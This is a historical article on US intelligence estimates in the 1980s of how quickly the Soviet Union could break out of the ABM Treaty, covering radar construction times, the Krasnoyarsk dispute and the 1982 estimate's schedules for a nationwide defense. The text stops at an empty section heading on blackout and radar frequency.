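# US Estimates of Soviet Missile-Defense Breakout in the 1980s and Radar Construction as Warning Time

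## What was a breakout from the ABM Treaty?

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. A breakout meant leaving or violating the treaty to field such a defense before the other side could respond. During the 1980s, US intelligence agencies and the Defense Department tried to estimate how fast the Soviet Union could do this, and officials and outside experts argued over whether the United States would have advance warning. Much of that argument was about radar, because a nationwide defense seemed to need very large radars, which took years to build.

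President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It stayed in force until a US withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, according to NTI, a nonprofit that keeps histories of arms agreements.

### What the treaty allowed and forbade

Both countries relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack, and a missile defense could weaken that retaliation. If one side built a defense, the other would want more missiles and warheads to get through it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued to Congress in June 1972 that a limit on defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems." The briefing appears in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

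Missile defenses also raised fears of a first strike, because a defense that would fail against a full-scale attack might still cope with retaliation from a country whose forces had already been badly damaged. In CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense*, a secret estimate of October 1982, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets would have little confidence in their defenses against an undamaged US force but would see considerable value in them against a weakened one. The agencies also believed that the Soviet leadership signed the treaty in 1972 partly to keep the United States from protecting its Minuteman missiles, which Soviet forces would have wanted to destroy early in a war.

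The central ban is in Article I of the ABM Treaty (1972). Each country agreed not to deploy a defense of its territory and not to provide "a base for such a defense". The treaty does not define "base", but the word matters because a country can lay the groundwork for a nationwide defense long before it has one.

Article III makes narrow exceptions. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, each with a radius of 150 kilometers and no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. A protocol of July 1974 reduced the limit to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The US site has been inactive since 1976, according to NTI, so the only ABM system operating in either country in the 1980s was the one around Moscow.

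Several other articles were meant to keep the parties from evading these numerical limits. Article V banned ABM components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, as well as launchers with rapid reload. Article VI prohibited giving other weapons, such as air-defense missiles, the ability to counter long-range ballistic missiles. Test ranges could hold no more than fifteen ABM launchers in total.

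Article VI also required each country to put any new early-warning radar, which detects incoming missiles at long range, on the edge of its territory and facing outward. Such a radar mostly covers areas outside the country, so it is less useful for directing a defense of the interior.

### What a nationwide defense consists of

The treaty names interceptors, launchers and radars as the components of an ABM system. A working defense also needs communications to link them, and its radars differ in size and function.

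- Interceptors are the missiles that destroy incoming warheads. The *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967) describes two American types. Spartan was to reach warheads in space, at altitudes up to 280 nautical miles and several hundred miles from its launch site, so it could defend a large area. Sprint was to catch the survivors below 100,000 feet and within 25 miles. Both would have carried nuclear warheads.
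- Launchers hold and fire the interceptors, either from underground silos or from the surface.
- Engagement radars are the smaller radars at an interceptor site. They track one or more targets closely enough for an interceptor to hit them.
- Large radars find and follow many objects at long range. The modern kind is the large phased-array radar (LPAR), a building-sized radar that steers its beam electronically. Some large radars only give early warning. Others support battle management, which means tracking incoming warheads and assigning them to interceptor sites.
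- Command links carry target tracks and firing orders between the large radars, the commanders and the interceptor sites.

Suppose that in the early 1980s a US warhead is on a half-hour flight, more or less, from North America to a target near Moscow. An early-warning radar on the Soviet border detects the warhead when it rises above the radar's horizon, and operators estimate where it will land. One of the large radars near Moscow then finds the warhead and tracks it more closely. Commanders use computers to assign the warhead to an interceptor site and send the tracking data there.

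Engineers call this track handover data. It specifies which small patch of sky the engagement radar should search, at what distance, and when. Without it, the engagement radar has to find a small, very fast object by itself and has less time to deal with it.

Once the engagement radar has a firm track on the warhead, the crew fires a long-range interceptor toward the point where the two should meet. A nuclear explosion there is meant to destroy the warhead outside the atmosphere. If the warhead survives, a site that also has short-range interceptors can try again a few seconds before impact. By then the air has slowed and scattered much of the light material that may have been traveling with the warhead. Such material is a type of penetration aid, a general term for decoys, chaff (clouds of fine wire that reflect radar), jammers and other devices that help warheads get past a defense.

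Stopping a single warhead is easier than stopping a real attack, which could send hundreds together, hide them among decoys and aim some of them at the radars. In 1982 the US agencies disagreed about how well an interceptor site could work on its own, but they all accepted that the Soviet systems they were considering would work best with handover data from large radars.

### The Moscow system

The Moscow defenses that the treaty permitted had four launch sites in 1982, with interceptors above ground and engagement radars beside them. Two large radars, which Western analysts called Dog House and Cat House, found and tracked targets. The CIA volume describes this as a single-layer defense, able to intercept warheads only outside the atmosphere. It could probably have handled a small attack without penetration aids, but a larger attack would soon have used up the interceptors.

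The Soviets were already rebuilding the Moscow ABM system. They were digging silos for long-range interceptors and fast short-range ones, and building a new large phased-array radar (LPAR) with all-round coverage at Pushkino, north of the city. US intelligence agencies expected the finished system to have the full 100 launchers allowed by the treaty and to protect selected targets against "some tens" of US warheads of the types then in service, a small fraction of the US arsenal. But the work also gave Soviet industry practice in making every part of an ABM system, and Soviet crews practice in running one, without violating the treaty.

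### Three ways out of the treaty

Two measures of time recur throughout the debate. Lead time is the time from the decision to build something until it works. Warning time is the time from the detection of a breakout until the forbidden capability works. Warning time is normally shorter, because a government can decide, order parts and start work before anyone abroad notices.

How much shorter depends on how the country leaves. The simplest way is open withdrawal under Article XV, which let either party leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, provided it gave six months' notice and explained its reasons. American officials saw this as an option for their own side from the start. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of US notes from the month of the signing, states that the United States "can break out" by invoking an overriding national interest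 if the threat to its retaliatory forces grows. President George W. Bush used the withdrawal clause in December 2001, when he gave notice. Six months is short compared with the years needed to build a nationwide defense, so the notice period was never the main protection. How much the leaving party had already built when it gave notice mattered more.

A secret violation gives no notice, so the other side has to detect it. Article XII relies for this on "national technical means", a diplomatic term for satellites and other intelligence equipment that a country operates from outside the other's territory. Each party promised not to interfere with this equipment or use deliberate concealment against it. A satellite is much more likely to spot a launch site or a huge radar than to count missiles inside a factory. The large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inland in Siberia, was too big to hide, and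 the Soviet government eventually admitted that it violated the treaty.

The third route, legal preparation followed by rapid deployment, is the hardest to judge from outside. A government could lawfully test new interceptors and radars at its ranges, replace an old system with a better one, train crews and put early-warning radars all around its borders. The numerical limits in Article III apply to deployment, and no article sets a ceiling on production. If the leaders then decided to break out, much of the lead time would already have passed, and other countries would have only the remainder as warning. The treaty's wording leaves open whether such preparations amount to a forbidden "base".

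This case troubled US analysts most. The agencies wrote in 1982 that the evidence did not show "with any certainty" whether the Soviets were preparing to exceed the treaty's limits, but it did show that they were steadily becoming better able to do so. These findings are compatible because a factory supplying the permitted Moscow system looks much like one preparing to supply a nationwide system.

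### How the agencies wrote their estimates

The 1982 document is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. The Director of Central Intelligence issued it, and a board of agency heads concurred "except as noted in the text". The participants were the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency, and the intelligence offices of the State Department, the Energy Department and the armed services. The President's national security adviser had asked for it to help with decisions on arms control, US weapons programs and the treaty.

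An agency that disagrees with an NIE can have its dissent printed beside the main text as an "alternative view", with a footnote naming the official who holds it. For example, agencies disagreed about the chance that the Soviet Union would abandon the treaty and exceed its limits during the 1980s. The main text put it at about 10 to 30 percent. The Army's intelligence chief thought it was 10 percent or less, though higher in the 1990s. The State Department's intelligence bureau also considered a breakout unlikely, and doubted that Soviet defenses could significantly change the strategic balance in the 1980s. The director of the DIA held that nobody could confidently assign numerical weights to the Soviet motives, and that the main text might have understated the danger.

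The figure of "10 to 30 percent" leaves out the dissents, which went in both directions. It was a judgment with no calculation behind it, and the agencies wrote that they had difficulty assigning probabilities to competing interpretations of the evidence.

On some technical questions the CIA volume presents "one view" and "another view", with no majority position. CIA analysts hold one side of several of these disputes, which is a reason not to read the whole document as the CIA's opinion.

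In the estimate, a "widespread" defense is one that protects key military, leadership and industrial targets, either across the whole country or only in the western USSR. Even "nationwide" does not mean that every town is covered. The agencies estimated what the Soviets could build and by when, but they had not worked out how well it would protect the country, and they said that its performance in a real attack was a major uncertainty.

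### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Five months after the estimate, on March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics named Star Wars, aimed to defend the whole United States, with many of the weapons and sensors in space. Deploying such a defense would have meant changing the treaty or leaving it. The National Academies wrote that renewed American interest in a nationwide defense had "raised serious questions" about the treaty's future.

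From then on, claims about how fast the Soviets could build a defense also had implications for American policy. If Moscow was preparing to break out, the treaty was restraining only the United States. Reagan's officials cited Soviet work on missile defense as a reason to press on with SDI and new offensive missiles.

Defenders of the treaty could have found support in the same intelligence. In 1982 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to withdraw on its own initiative, but that it would "almost certainly" move to deploy a widespread defense rapidly if the United States withdrew first. But the estimate was secret, and people outside the government learned about Soviet defenses mostly from what officials chose to release.

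## Why was radar construction expected to give years of warning?

American officials expected years of warning because a nationwide missile defense seemed to need several large phased-array radars, each of which would take several years to build and could not be hidden. Satellites could not count interceptors being made in factories, but they could photograph a large radar under construction. The ABM Treaty restricted where each country could build such radars and for what purpose, so a government planning a breakout would have to begin with a conspicuous violation, long before its defense worked.

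Engineers call the slowest part of a program the pacing item because it sets the program's completion date. If interceptors take three years and radars take eight, and work on both starts together, the defense takes eight years, even if the interceptors are bought faster.

### From radars to warning

The argument starts from the number of warheads in a large attack. *Chapter 2. NIKE-X SYSTEM*, part of an engineering history of American missile defense, explains that Nike Zeus, an early US Army system, needed one radar to track each target and another to track the interceptor sent against it. Defending against many warheads therefore required many pairs of radars, which became too expensive as the expected attack grew. A single phased array can track many targets at once, so anyone who wanted to stop more than a handful of warheads would want phased arrays, including some large enough to detect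 targets at long range.

A large phased-array radar is very hard to hide. *Construction Activity at Pechora Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (National Photographic Interpretation Center, 1977) describes one from satellite photographs, near Pechora in the north of European Russia. The receiver stood 86 meters high, with an antenna face 95 meters long, and the transmitter had its own building some distance away. The site also had a new power line, double security fences, and a construction base with its own railway and about 100 buildings.

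There were also few large radars. In late 1988, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci counted nine new ones outside Moscow, three of them working, in his *Report to the President on Responses to Soviet ABM Treaty Violations*. Analysts can study nine buildings individually, and they can start before the radars are switched on. The antenna face is part of the building, so a photograph shows which direction the radar will cover.

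Under the ABM Treaty, whether a large phased-array radar was legal depended on its location and purpose. The treaty allowed these radars for ABM defense inside the one permitted area, for testing at ABM test ranges, for early warning from the edge of the country, for tracking objects in space, and for verifying arms agreements. An early-warning radar deep inside the country, facing across it, violated the treaty as soon as it was built.

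In a 1986 newspaper article, *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, Peter Zimmerman, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that the rate at which either country could build missile-defense radars "very likely is the most severe restriction" on how fast it could break out. He said this was why the negotiators had restricted radars.

Zimmerman's argument applied to both countries. The United States was replacing its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased arrays, and he considered these as much a violation as the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Reagan administration replied that the treaty allowed it to modernize radars that had existed in 1972. Zimmerman expected each side to have eight large radars once it had finished those under way or planned. He proposed that both then stop building and leave the existing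 ones unchanged.

Zimmerman's claim was about the rate at which the Soviet Union could build radars, which depends on how many it could build at once as well as how long each one took. Six radars that take eight years each would take 48 years if a country could build only one at a time, but about eight if it had enough specialists and factories to build them all at once. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had at least six large radars under construction at the same time, so the second case was closer to the truth. The expected years of warning therefore came much more from the time needed to build each radar than from a limit on how many could be built at once.

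### What the negotiators wanted

The negotiating record of 1971 and 1972 contains the main idea, though less clearly than later officials remembered it. American diplomats pressed for radar limits over Soviet resistance. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that the American draft of July 1971 already restricted phased-array radars. The US delegation also wanted to cap the number of ABM radars by confining them to designated complexes. When the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, questioned this in September, his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, refused to drop it.

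On November 30 the Soviet side proposed the general ban on territorial defense that became Article I. The Americans liked it but suspected that it might be a way to fend off their radar proposals, and they reported to Washington that "broad undertakings" could not replace specific limits. According to the Archive, Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, told his superiors on December 20, 1971, that the treaty had to limit ABM radars to keep a signatory from having so many that it could break out and set up an area defense. His concern was the number of radars, and the Archive's summary includes no figure for years of warning.

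Large radars outside the ABM system were harder to deal with because a country could build one to track satellites and later use it to track warheads. In April 1972 the Soviet side offered to ban any such radar that matched the smallest modern phased array at its own ABM sites. Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the US delegation, objected that this was vague and would set unequal standards, since the smallest Soviet radar might be bigger than the smallest American one.

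In the *Agreed Statements Regarding the Treaty*, the two governments defined a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters. A phased-array radar with a potential above three million had to serve one of the permitted purposes. This threshold is low for a long-range radar. The transmitting antenna of a Pechora radar measures about 30 by 40 meters, or 1,200 square meters, so a mean power of only 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle uses, would bring it to the threshold.

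In its article-by-article analysis of the treaty, the State Department interpreted the ban on providing a "base" for a nationwide defense as covering ABM radars, and also radars built for other purposes if they could serve as such a base.

The explicit language about lead time comes from later documents. In September 1988, Nitze and Timbie advised Secretary of State George Shultz on how to settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute. They wrote in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* that in 1972 there had been "mutual recognition" of how long large radars took to build compared with the rest of an ABM system, and that this was the motive for the treaty's radar limits. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988) instructed American diplomats to make the same point in that summer's review of the treaty.

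Paul Nitze's account carries some weight because he was a member of the US delegation in 1971 and 1972. But the memorandum supplied arguments for use against the Soviet government sixteen years later, and the word "mutual" is hard to reconcile with the record of April 1972, when the Soviet negotiators showed much less interest than the Americans in constraining radars. There is good evidence that the Americans reasoned this way, but little that the Soviet negotiators did.

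### How long the radars took

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, used Russian memoirs and military publications to date the Soviet program. His dates can be compared with what American analysts saw in overhead imagery. The earliest American observations are in the CIA's *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* (1976). The dates of the Krasnoyarsk radar's discovery and dismantling come from two Los Angeles Times articles, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* and *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), respectively.

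For comparison, the table includes the battle-management radar at Pushkino and the American radar at Thule. Zimmerman described the Thule radar as nearly complete in 1986. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet government paper from later in the dispute, held by the National Security Archive, lists it as already on duty. A dash means that neither Podvig nor the American documents give the date.

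| Radar | Decision or start | US detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pechora | Order in April 1975; first work in November 1974 by US dating, September 1975 by Russian dating | By February 1976 | Working in 1984, about 9 years after the order |
| Gabala, Azerbaijan | Order in April 1975 | — | Working in 1985, about 10 years after the order |
| Krasnoyarsk | Approval in September 1979 | 1983 | Never worked; dismantling began in 1990 |
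| Balkhash and Mishelevka | Approval in September 1979 | By 1983 | Both still unfinished in 2002 |
| Skrunda and Mukachevo | Approval in September 1979; work began after 1983 | — | Neither worked; construction at Mukachevo stopped in 1991, and Latvia demolished the Skrunda buildings in 1995 |
| Pushkino (Moscow ABM system) | Under way by 1982 | By 1982 | Fully working about 1989 |
| Thule, Greenland (United States) | Under way by October 1985 | Publicly known | On duty by 1989 |

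Only two radars of the full Pechora type ever worked, so any average construction time would rest on two cases. Both were about five years late, according to Podvig. The Soviet government had therefore planned to finish them in four or five years, which is the more cautious figure for estimating a breakout. In September 1976, CIA analysts wrote that Pechora probably would not be working before 1979, about when Soviet planners wanted it.

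The unfinished radars are limited evidence of how long construction took, because Soviet leaders stopped work at Krasnoyarsk after American protests and the breakup of the Soviet Union ended work at other sites. Still, Balkhash and Mishelevka had been under construction since 1983 or earlier, and neither was ready at the end of the decade.

Most of the time needed to build a radar went into work that could not be seen from outside. The work had three overlapping stages: putting up the building, installing the electronics, and testing the system until it was reliable. At Pechora the building went up quickly once work was under way. The main antenna building was at an early stage in February 1976, and the CIA described it as nearly complete by August. By March 1977 the receiver looked finished on the outside and the transmitter was about half built, but the radar did not work for another seven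 years.

To explain the delay at Pechora, Podvig cites Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet general who later recalled serious problems with the radar's data-processing hardware and software. Satellite photographs could not show software faults, so although American analysts could see the radar building from 1977 on, they could tell little from its exterior about whether the radar would be working in one year or seven.

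Testing can also take years, and people can disagree about when it ends. The first Soviet early-warning radars, an older type that Western analysts called Hen House, were under construction from 1963 or 1964 and entered service in August 1970, but Votintsev held that this first system was not fully operational until 1976. When a radar first transmits, it is still some way from being able to direct interceptors. The US Defense Department reported that the prototype of a smaller ABM radar, the Missile Site Radar, began transmitting in the Pacific in September 1968 and that further checks started the following March.

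### Working out the warning time

Warning time is what remains of the lead time after detection:

**warning time = lead time − detection delay**

The detection delay runs from the government's decision to the day when another country notices. Warning is enough only if it is longer than the time that the other country needs to work out what it is looking at, choose a response, and carry the response out:

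**warning time > time to judge + time to decide + time to respond**

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. One country secretly decides to build a nationwide defense, and its rival plans to respond by fitting its missiles with better penetration aids.

- Lead time, set by the large radars: 96 months
- Detection delay: 24 months
- Warning time: 96 − 24 = 72 months
- Time to judge what the radars are for: 12 months
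- Time to decide on a response: 6 months
- Time to develop and install the penetration aids: 36 months
- Total time needed: 12 + 6 + 36 = 54 months

The rival has 18 months to spare. Now suppose that the builders avoid the kind of software trouble that held up Pechora and finish in 60 months. Although the radars are just as large and satellites find them just as early, warning time falls by three years to 36 months. The rival still has years of warning, but its response comes 18 months too late.

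The actual dates for Pechora give a longer warning time. American analysts were watching it by February 1976 and it began working in 1984, so they had about eight years' notice of an early-warning radar that the treaty allowed.

The same reasoning lay behind an American demand over Krasnoyarsk. If a government stops building a radar but leaves the buildings standing, it can later resume from that point, and other countries will have only the remaining construction time as warning. Nitze and Timbie therefore set two criteria for a settlement. The Soviet Union had to remove any early-warning capability from the site, and the time needed to build a forbidden radar there had to return to the period "envisioned when the Treaty was negotiated."

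In practice they wanted the Soviets to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them. The power supply and support structures could stay. The State Department's instructions from earlier that summer had been stricter. American diplomats were to reject a construction freeze or any offer merely to remove the equipment from the buildings, and to ask the Soviets to blow up the foundations.

Neither document mentions computers, which seem to have caused much of the delay at Pechora. A government could dismantle a radar building in full view and store working data-processing equipment in a warehouse. Demolition would restore, with some certainty, the part of the lead time spent on visible construction, but it would restore the rest only if the electronics could not be kept elsewhere.

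### What the argument depends on

Radar construction gives years of warning only if a defense needs large radars. In late 1988, by Carlucci's account, the US intelligence agencies agreed that the new Soviet radars had the technical potential to supply target tracks to a widespread ABM system, but they disagreed about whether the Soviets would deploy a system that relied on them. If interceptor sites could find targets well enough with their own transportable radars, the large radars would improve the defense, but the lead time would depend only on how long the sites took to build.

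A defense's need for large radars also depends on the attack it faces. Tracking data handed over by a distant radar matters less against the weakened retaliation that would follow a Soviet first strike than against a full attack. The claim that large radars were indispensable therefore rested on an assumption about how good a defense Soviet leaders would insist on having.

The warning also depended on the Soviets not already having large radars built for some permitted purpose. This was the weakest point, because the treaty did not limit the number of early-warning radars around a country's edge. American analysts saw the difficulty from the start. The CIA's 1976 memorandum to Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of Defense and others stated that Pechora complied with the treaty but that its capabilities raised the possibility of battle management. A 1985 US government report, quoted in the newspaper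 article *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, describes an effort in talks with the Soviets to reduce the chance that radars exempt from the ABM limits could become the base for a nationwide missile defense.

As of 1988, eight of the nine large radars outside Moscow were legal under the ABM Treaty. Once they were operating, the Soviet Union would have legally finished the slowest part of building a nationwide defense, and the remaining time would depend on how quickly it could build interceptor sites. Carlucci's Defense Department warned that such a defense could then follow "with little or no prior warning."

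The ABM Treaty restricted early-warning radars less than the State Department's early reading of "base" had suggested. In June 1985 the United States told the Soviet side that neither country could violate Article I without also violating one of the treaty's more specific articles. A ring of early-warning radars, each on the border and facing outward, violated none of those articles, so on that reading the whole ring could be lawful even if it would later serve a nationwide defense.

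Soviet experience shows that a radar able to track warheads does not automatically supply tracks that an interceptor site can use. Podvig reports serious compatibility problems between the Moscow defenses and the Hen House radars at Olenegorsk and Skrunda, even though the radars' main task was probably to alert those defenses. Linking eight early-warning radars to new interceptor sites across the country would also have taken time. But that work takes place in computer rooms and cable ducts, so it would have lengthened the lead time without adding much visible evidence.

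Finally, the warning depends on someone detecting the radar early and identifying its purpose. The Krasnoyarsk radar was discovered in 1983, perhaps four years after Soviet leaders approved it. The Soviet government then described it as a space-tracking radar, a permitted type with no restrictions on location.

The American government conceded that it was difficult to tell radars apart by their appearance. In 1988, the State Department instructed diplomats to reject a Soviet proposal to classify radars by their measurable characteristics, on the grounds that comparing what satellites and other remote sensors could observe would give "only ambiguous conclusions" about which were ABM radars and which were for early warning. It wanted to judge each radar by its place in the wider Soviet program. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's senior officer for Soviet strategic programs, told a congressional committee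 that tracking data from the Krasnoyarsk radar could serve for early warning or "to feed an ABM system," according to the New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986).

The rule about location was valuable because it partly avoided this problem. An analyst could see that an early-warning radar was in a prohibited location without knowing what was inside it. If the location was allowed, analysts could conclude very little from the building. When CIA analysts played down the danger from Pechora in 1976, they relied on evidence from beyond the site. They saw no sign that the Soviets meant to deploy interceptors anywhere except around Moscow.

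## How fast did the 1982 intelligence estimate say a nationwide defense could be built?

In October 1982, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could build a nationwide defense with 2,000 launchers in six to eleven years. The range came mainly from uncertainty about radars. If the Soviets had to build a network of new large radars deep inside the country, they would finish in 1993, eleven years after an assumed decision in 1982. If the large radars they already had or were building were good enough, they would finish between 1990 and 1992. If their factories could also produce the smaller engagement radars fast enough, they would finish in 1988.

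The White House had asked for the study because officials disagreed about what the Soviets were doing. On June 10, 1981, Richard Allen, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, that he was concerned about the consequences of a Soviet breakout and that some people considered the agencies' analysis inadequate. He asked for a fresh look at its assumptions. Two weeks later, the Director of Central Intelligence's *IIM* (1981) notified the agencies that a joint paper was planned. In July, Henry Rowen, who chaired the council of senior analysts under Casey, sent the National Intelligence Council's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum (IIM): Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1981), which set early November as the target for approval and asked for "detailed presentations of alternative assessments." The agencies finished almost a year after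 that target and recorded disagreements on most of the important questions.

### Four sizes of defense

The agencies worked out schedules for four defenses larger than the treaty allowed. Each had 500 launchers in silos around Moscow instead of the permitted 100, and three also had aboveground launchers elsewhere.

- Option 1 had 500 launchers, all at Moscow.
- Option 1A had 1,400 launchers, with 900 of them aboveground to protect key targets in the western USSR.
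- Option 2 had 2,000 launchers, with 1,500 of them aboveground across the whole country.
- Option 3 had 3,500 launchers, with 3,000 of them aboveground across the whole country.

The aboveground launchers were part of the rapidly deployable system, which the Soviets were still developing. According to the CIA volume, the Soviets could set up a single site in months rather than years. The agencies assumed that each site would have both long-range and short-range interceptors.

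These sizes were only illustrative. The analysts had not calculated how many launchers Soviet planners would want against any particular American attack, and they advised readers to focus more on the pace of deployment than on the final totals. Still, they considered Option 2 the most realistic and expected a Soviet deployment on about that scale whichever country left the treaty first.

The agencies estimated that Option 2 would take about 13 percent of all Soviet spending on strategic forces over ten years, compared with a little over 2 percent for the Moscow system that the treaty allowed. They warned that their methods for estimating Soviet military costs were very uncertain. But they did not think cost would stop Soviet leaders who had decided they needed the defense.

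### Three build-up cases

For each option, the agencies projected three schedules, called Force A, Force B and Force C. In all three, the Soviets make the program a high priority and begin the necessary production work in 1982, and the first launchers beyond the treaty limit appear in about 1985. The agencies chose 1982 arbitrarily. They added that if the Soviets had already made their decision, deployment could reach its peak rate a year or two earlier.

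The schedules differ in their pacing items.

- In Force A, the pace depends on producing engagement radars and building launch sites. A defense that extends beyond the western USSR also needs a network of new large radars.
- In Force B, the existing large radars and those under construction are sufficient, so the pace depends only on engagement radars and launch sites.
- In Force C, the existing large radars are again sufficient and engagement radars are plentiful, so the pace depends only on building launch sites. Some of the launchers at Moscow are also aboveground instead of in silos.

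The agencies considered several other possible bottlenecks, including communications networks, nuclear warheads and crew training, but did not expect any of them to determine how fast a nationwide defense could be built.

The table gives their completion dates, with the number of years from the assumed 1982 decision in parentheses.

| Defense | Force A | Force B | Force C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: 500 launchers at Moscow | 1991 (9) | 1989–91 (7–9) | 1988 (6) |
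| Option 1A: 1,400 launchers, western USSR | 1991 (9) | 1989–91 (7–9) | 1988 (6) |
| Option 2: 2,000 launchers, nationwide | 1993 (11) | 1990–92 (8–10) | 1988 (6) |
| Option 3: 3,500 launchers, nationwide | 2000 (18) | 1995–99 (13–17) | 1991 (9) |

The agencies summarized these results by writing that widespread defenses could be in place "by the late 1980s or early 1990s." That range includes both 1988 and 1993, and which date applies depends on which radars the defense needs. In the main text's description of what the Soviets would probably do after leaving the treaty, the agencies gave the early 1990s for Option 2. That date fits Force A or Force B better than Force C.

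Air Force intelligence considered Force C implausible because building at that rate would compete seriously with other Soviet military programs. By a rough calculation, Force C would require the Soviets to add about 630 launchers a year to go from 100 in 1985 to 2,000 in 1988, compared with about 240 a year for Force A. The averages for Option 3 are similar, at about 570 a year for Force C and 230 for Force A, so the two cases differ mainly in construction rate.

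### How much delay came from each kind of radar

Subtracting one schedule from another gives a first idea of how much each bottleneck mattered.

| Defense | Years by which Force A is later than Force B | Years by which Force B is later than Force C |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0–2 | 1–3 |
| Option 1A | 0–2 | 1–3 |
| Option 2 | 1–3 | 2–4 |
| Option 3 | 1–5 | 4–8 |

For Option 2, the new large radars appear to add one to three years, but even this is probably too much. Force B can also finish up to two years before Force A under Options 1 and 1A, which do not include the new radar network, so something other than large radars must explain that difference. The early end of Force B's range may rest on a more optimistic assumption about factories or construction crews. If Force A is compared only with the late end of that range, it takes no longer for Options 1 and 1A and exactly one year longer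 for Options 2 and 3. On that reading, the large radars delayed a nationwide defense by about a year.

The delay seems short for radars that were expected to give years of warning because the Soviets would have built everything at the same time. The radars could therefore delay the program only by as long as they took beyond the next slowest part. At the pace of the Pechora and Gabala radars, which took nine or ten years, new ones ordered in 1982 might have been ready in 1991 or 1992, but Force B's engagement radars and launch sites could have taken until 1992 anyway.

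Building new large radars would have delayed the defense more if its other parts had been ready sooner. The agencies did not include a case in which the Soviets had plenty of engagement radars but still needed new large ones. In that case, the launch sites could have been ready in 1988, as in Force C, but the defense would have had to wait until the early 1990s for the large radars. The large radars could therefore have added one year or perhaps four or five, depending on how quickly Soviet factories could produce the smaller engagement radars.

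Producing engagement radars seems to have mattered more in the agencies' own figures. Force B takes two to four years longer than Force C for Option 2, and four to eight years longer for Option 3. However, Force C also puts some of the Moscow launchers aboveground, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of radar production. The agencies wrote that the Soviets could complete the Moscow part several years sooner with aboveground launchers than with silos, which are slow to build. The one to three years that Force C saves at Moscow might therefore come entirely from the change of launchers.

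This problem is less serious with Option 3. If the Moscow silos follow the same schedule as in Option 1, they are complete by 1991 at the latest in Force B, but the whole defense takes until at least 1995. Most of the extra time must therefore be needed to produce engagement radars for thousands of aboveground launchers.

DIA thought the factories for this work already existed, at least in part. Its director said the rapidly deployable system used components similar to those in the new defenses at Moscow. If that was right, the Soviets could have shortened the longest delay in the table by expanding, out of sight of American satellites, the production lines they were legally using for Moscow.

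### Could the radars on the border manage a battle?

Force A includes new large radars because some agencies doubted that the existing ones could manage a battle. In 1982 the Soviet Union had 15 older Hen House radars around its edges and five new large radars that were working or under construction. All the agencies agreed that these peripheral radars had the technical potential to supply target tracks to a widespread defense, but they disagreed about whether the Soviets would rely on them in a war.

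A defense of only the western USSR would have been easier to build. The two large radars near Moscow, Dog House and Cat House, could support interceptor sites across much of that region, although the defense would probably also need tracking data from other radars. The new radar at Pushkino might provide it, but the agencies could not tell whether that radar could search for targets at long range. If it could, it would fill gaps in the coverage of the older Moscow radars. The eastern part of the country had no comparable radars, so Force A includes new large radars only for the nationwide options.

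CIA analysts and the State Department's intelligence bureau argued that the United States could quickly defeat a defense that relied on the peripheral radars. The radars were close to the border and lightly defended, so missiles and aircraft could reach them more easily than they could reach radars in the interior. They faced only outward, so they could not detect a missile coming from behind, and adding interceptors nearby would not fix that. They also left gaps in the coverage needed for battle management, and their low frequencies made them especially vulnerable to the effects of nuclear explosions on radar signals.

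The CIA and State Department therefore thought that a defense reaching beyond the western USSR would need four or five new large radars. These would be in the interior, cover all directions and use higher frequencies. The treaty prohibited such radars, and as of October 1982 the agencies had not seen any under construction. American analysts discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar the following year.

DIA and Army intelligence considered the existing radars suitable, including the old Hen Houses. They argued that in the most likely kinds of war, aircraft and cruise missiles would not destroy the radars in time to stop them from tracking American ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles could arrive soon enough, but they could hit a radar in the interior just as well as one on the border. The Soviets would also probably add interceptors to protect the border radars against attacks from behind.

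These arguments partly rested on different assumptions about who would strike first. The agencies wrote that an attacker might need hundreds of warheads to be confident of destroying all the large radars, though considerably fewer could open selected corridors through the defense. If the United States struck first, it could set aside warheads for the radars and coordinate the attack. After a Soviet first strike, it would have fewer warheads and might have trouble coordinating them. The case for relying on the peripheral radars was therefore strongest if the Soviets struck first, which was also when the agencies thought Soviet leaders would value a defense most.

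The main text combined the two positions. If the Soviets left the treaty, they would be in a hurry, so they would use every large radar available, defend those on the border, and probably build new ones in the interior to improve the system. DIA and Army intelligence did not rule out additional radars but saw no evidence that any were planned. According to the main text, interceptor sites would start operating before the new radars were ready. The 1993 date in Force A is therefore for the complete nationwide system, parts of which could have been working years earlier.

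### Blackout and radar frequency

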